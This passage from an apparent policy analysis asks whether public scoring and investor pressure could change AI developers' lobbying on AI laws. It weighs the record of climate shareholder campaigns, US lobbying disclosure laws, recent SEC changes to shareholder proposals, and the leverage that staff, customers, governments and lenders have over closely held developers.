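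Hastreiter's comparison separated what companies promised from what they did, though it didn't cover lobbying. Climate Action 100+ led companies to set more ambitious medium- and long-term emission targets, but it had no detectable effect on short-term targets or on carbon emissions per unit of output. The effect on targets came mainly from companies that investors had added to the list at their own discretion, and investors may have picked those because they seemed likely to respond. The coalition's average stake in the companies on its list rose from 4% in 2017 to 19.5% in 2023, but companies in which it held a larger stake didn't respond more.

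AI developers might react in the same way, publishing a principle on responsible lobbying before they change what they ask legislators to do. A tracker that scored the principle highly would record success too early.

### What disclosure laws have changed

Studying laws that require every company to disclose avoids the selection bias of studying volunteers, but the laws' effects are hard to separate from other changes at the time. The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 tightened lobbying disclosure rules and made reports quarterly. The Congressional Research Service counted fewer reports in the fourth quarters of 2008 to 2010 than in filings from 2001 to 2007. The number of lobbyists and firms reporting that they had stopped working for a client stayed about the same.

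The number of reports may have fallen because the law reduced lobbying, because the new timetable changed what one report covered, or because a financial crisis began soon after the law passed. Without an unaffected group for comparison, the count isn't enough to separate these explanations. It also doesn't measure whether the remaining lobbyists asked for anything different.

*How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examines the share prices of companies affected by the same law. It assumes that the Act made lobbying less effective, but whether it did is part of what someone building a tracker would want to know. Share prices can show whether investors expected the Act to hurt companies that lobby heavily, but not whether those companies changed their positions.

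The evidence that people can work around the disclosure rules is firmer. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2024) studied former congressional officials who joined US lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. When one of these "shadow lobbyists" joined, a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10–20%, mostly because it gained new clients. A typical registered lobbyist brings in about as much. Clients seem to pay for help that the register never attributes to the person providing it. The study doesn't show that stricter disclosure created this work, but it does show that a stricter register could lead more of it to go unregistered.

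Companies can also swap one kind of influence for another. Fisch and Robertson give the example of BP, whose chief executive announced in 2002 that it would stop making political donations anywhere in the world. BP moved its political activity into lobbying instead. *Risky Business*, a study of rules on corporate political spending, notes that different kinds of political activity are rarely perfect substitutes, so a company that gives one up probably loses some influence. AI developers could do the reverse of BP, moving from letters that a tracker would score to super PACs and funded coalitions that it might miss. OpenAI was already funding its child-safety coalition before any tracker of this kind existed, but scoring could make such arrangements more attractive.

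Companies may also respond to scrutiny by saying less. Climate Action 100+ found that US and Canadian companies mentioned climate change less in their 2025 disclosures, which affected their assessments on targets, board oversight and executive pay. The timing suggests that American politics contributed more to this than the assessments did. Still, an AI developer now takes some risk when it publicly endorses a policy, because critics can quote the endorsement if it later circulates something weaker. Anthropic drew this criticism for its draft federal bill, and a company that had never endorsed an audit requirement would have avoided it.

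### Investors and the SEC since 2024

The climate campaigns grew under conditions that an AI campaign wouldn't have. Climate Action 100+ went from 225 members in 2017 to more than 700 in 2023, who together managed $68 trillion. Members began to leave in 2024, and by July 2025 Hastreiter counted just over 600. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee had accused the coalition of acting as a "climate cartel". Its 2025 results open with a page of warnings that members must make their own decisions and avoid even the appearance of an unlawful agreement. Investors who worked together to press AI developers about their lobbying could expect similar accusations.

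Shareholder proposals have also become harder to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include eligible proposals in the voting materials they send to shareholders. Companies that wanted to leave one out used to ask SEC staff for a letter saying the staff would not object. After new SEC guidance in 2025, companies left out 20 proposals on lobbying and political donations in the first half of the year, compared with three in the same period of 2024. Eight lobbying proposals reached the ballot, down from 21.

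Fisch and Robertson cite a report that political disclosure proposals won 42% support on average in 2025, more than in any year they studied, so the decline doesn't mean that shareholders lost interest. Average support may have been higher because only the stronger proposals remained.

The SEC's staff then stopped answering most requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Companies now decide for themselves whether to exclude a proposal, and shareholders who disagree have to sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counted five such lawsuits in one month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) describes a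 federal court order that made the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club include a proposal. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC, and a small religious investor may not be able to afford one.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has come to influence relations between companies and shareholders in a way nobody originally intended. Under the proposal, state law and each company's governing documents would determine what shareholders could put on the ballot.

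Shareholders can also demand a company's internal records under state law. New York State's pension fund sued the chipmaker Qualcomm in Delaware for its political spending records, and Qualcomm agreed in a settlement to disclose more. Fisch and Robertson doubt that this would work as well now, because a later court decision and 2025 changes to Delaware law have made such claims harder. If the SEC abolishes the rule, investors will lose their cheapest tool, whose use produced most of the evidence on disclosure.

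### Shareholder pressure on Alphabet and Meta

Shareholders of Meta and of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, can ask those companies about their lobbying on AI laws. Alphabet's shareholders may not get far, because companies that haven't settled after several proposals probably won't settle after one more. Alphabet was one of 14 companies that received ten or more proposals on political disclosure, lobbying or related subjects during the nine years that Fisch and Robertson studied. At companies that received only one proposal, nearly 70% of proposals were withdrawn, often after a settlement. The rate was below 30% at companies that received more than three.

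Insiders' voting control is a further obstacle. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders together control most of the votes at Alphabet, through shares that carry extra votes. Fisch and Robertson (2026), in a summary of their paper, write that average yearly support for political disclosure proposals ranged from 23% to 38%, and that boards take support of 30–35% seriously even though the proposal fails. Suppose insiders hold 55% of the votes and all oppose a proposal, while outside shareholders back it by 60% to 40%. The proposal gets 0.45 × 60 = 27%, which would look weak although most outside shareholders voted for it. Anyone reporting votes at these companies should also publish the level of support among outside shareholders.

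Microsoft and Amazon don't have a controlling shareholder, so a strong vote for a shareholder proposal would be harder to dismiss at either company. Microsoft is also a large investor in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Shareholders could use a proposal to ask Microsoft which AI bills it had lobbied on and how much it paid the associations that lobbied on them, but the proposal couldn't make OpenAI publish anything.

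Fisch and Robertson found that as more companies disclosed their political activity during the climate and election campaigns, fewer argued that disclosure would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Investors can still use this finding with frontier developers. There are only five, so if two or three published their positions, the others could find that argument harder to make.

### Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic

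Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in 2025, so the SEC's rule gave outsiders no way to submit proposals to them. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the registration document required for selling shares to the public, and it made another securities filing in October.

A securities filing alone reveals little about a company's lobbying. A company must describe the risks that could seriously affect its business, which may include new AI laws, but it doesn't have to list its position on each bill. The SEC is unlikely to require this because Congress has repeatedly barred it from making rules on the disclosure of political spending.

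Public trading matters more because it gives outside investors shares and votes, but Anthropic has been preparing to limit their influence. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that the company planned to give Dario Amodei and the other co-founders shares with extra votes, partly to protect them from outside shareholder pressure. A separate trust controls who sits on the board. If the SEC abolishes its rule on shareholder proposals, Anthropic's governing documents could also help decide whether shareholders may submit them at all. Outsiders who want Anthropic to adopt a disclosure standard may do better to ask the trust, which can choose directors who favour one.

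This structure may also protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to oppose safety laws because the laws cost money. Shareholder pressure on an AI company could easily favour weaker rules rather than stricter ones.

Other groups have some leverage over closely held developers:

- **Staff** are the best informed, because some of them know what the company asks for in private, and a developer can't easily replace its leading researchers. They could ask for an internal list of lobbying positions even if the company wouldn't publish one. An employee who leaked a letter to a legislator would be taking a bigger risk, since whistleblower protections in laws such as SB 53 are about safety dangers and probably don't cover lobbying.
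- **Business customers** could make disclosure a condition of large contracts. They would have to care about it more than about price and quality, and a single customer can usually be replaced.
- **Governments** buy AI too, and could ask for the same information when they award contracts. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much pressure a government can put on a supplier it disagrees with. A condition limited to publishing positions would be safer than one that let officials reward companies for the right positions.
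- **Lenders** to data-centre projects could demand to know about a borrower's exposure to new laws. They care mainly about repayment, though, and would probably keep the answers confidential.

None of these groups has the annual meeting and formal vote that made the climate campaigns possible, so their pressure would be harder to organise and measure.

### Early signs from AI

AI developers have already faced some public scoring and exposure. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 within about six months of the Future of Life Institute advising it to lobby less against state safety rules, but the advice may not have caused the endorsement. Google DeepMind got the same advice and published no position on the bill, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want matching state laws.

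The leak of Anthropic's draft federal bill had a clearer effect. Within four days, the company promised to change the preemption clause. Critics could quote a specific text, and Anthropic had a reputation for safety to protect. The response was much faster than any in the climate record, which suggests that publishing documents may influence companies more than publishing scores does. But this is only one case, and Meta, which has promised less on safety, might have ignored the same criticism, as the fossil fuel companies have ignored InfluenceMap's.

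A tracker's staff could test whether their work changes what companies publish. If the tracker covers 12 bills that are still some months from a vote, staff could choose six at random, publish their entries and ask the companies to fill the gaps, then do the same for the other six after 60 days. If companies filled many more gaps on the first six during those 60 days, that would be good evidence that asking in public works. With five developers, the test could detect only a large difference, and a company that changed its disclosure policy might publish its positions on all 12 bills at once. The test would also measure only what companies publish. Researchers would still need the letters to find out whether companies had changed their private requests.
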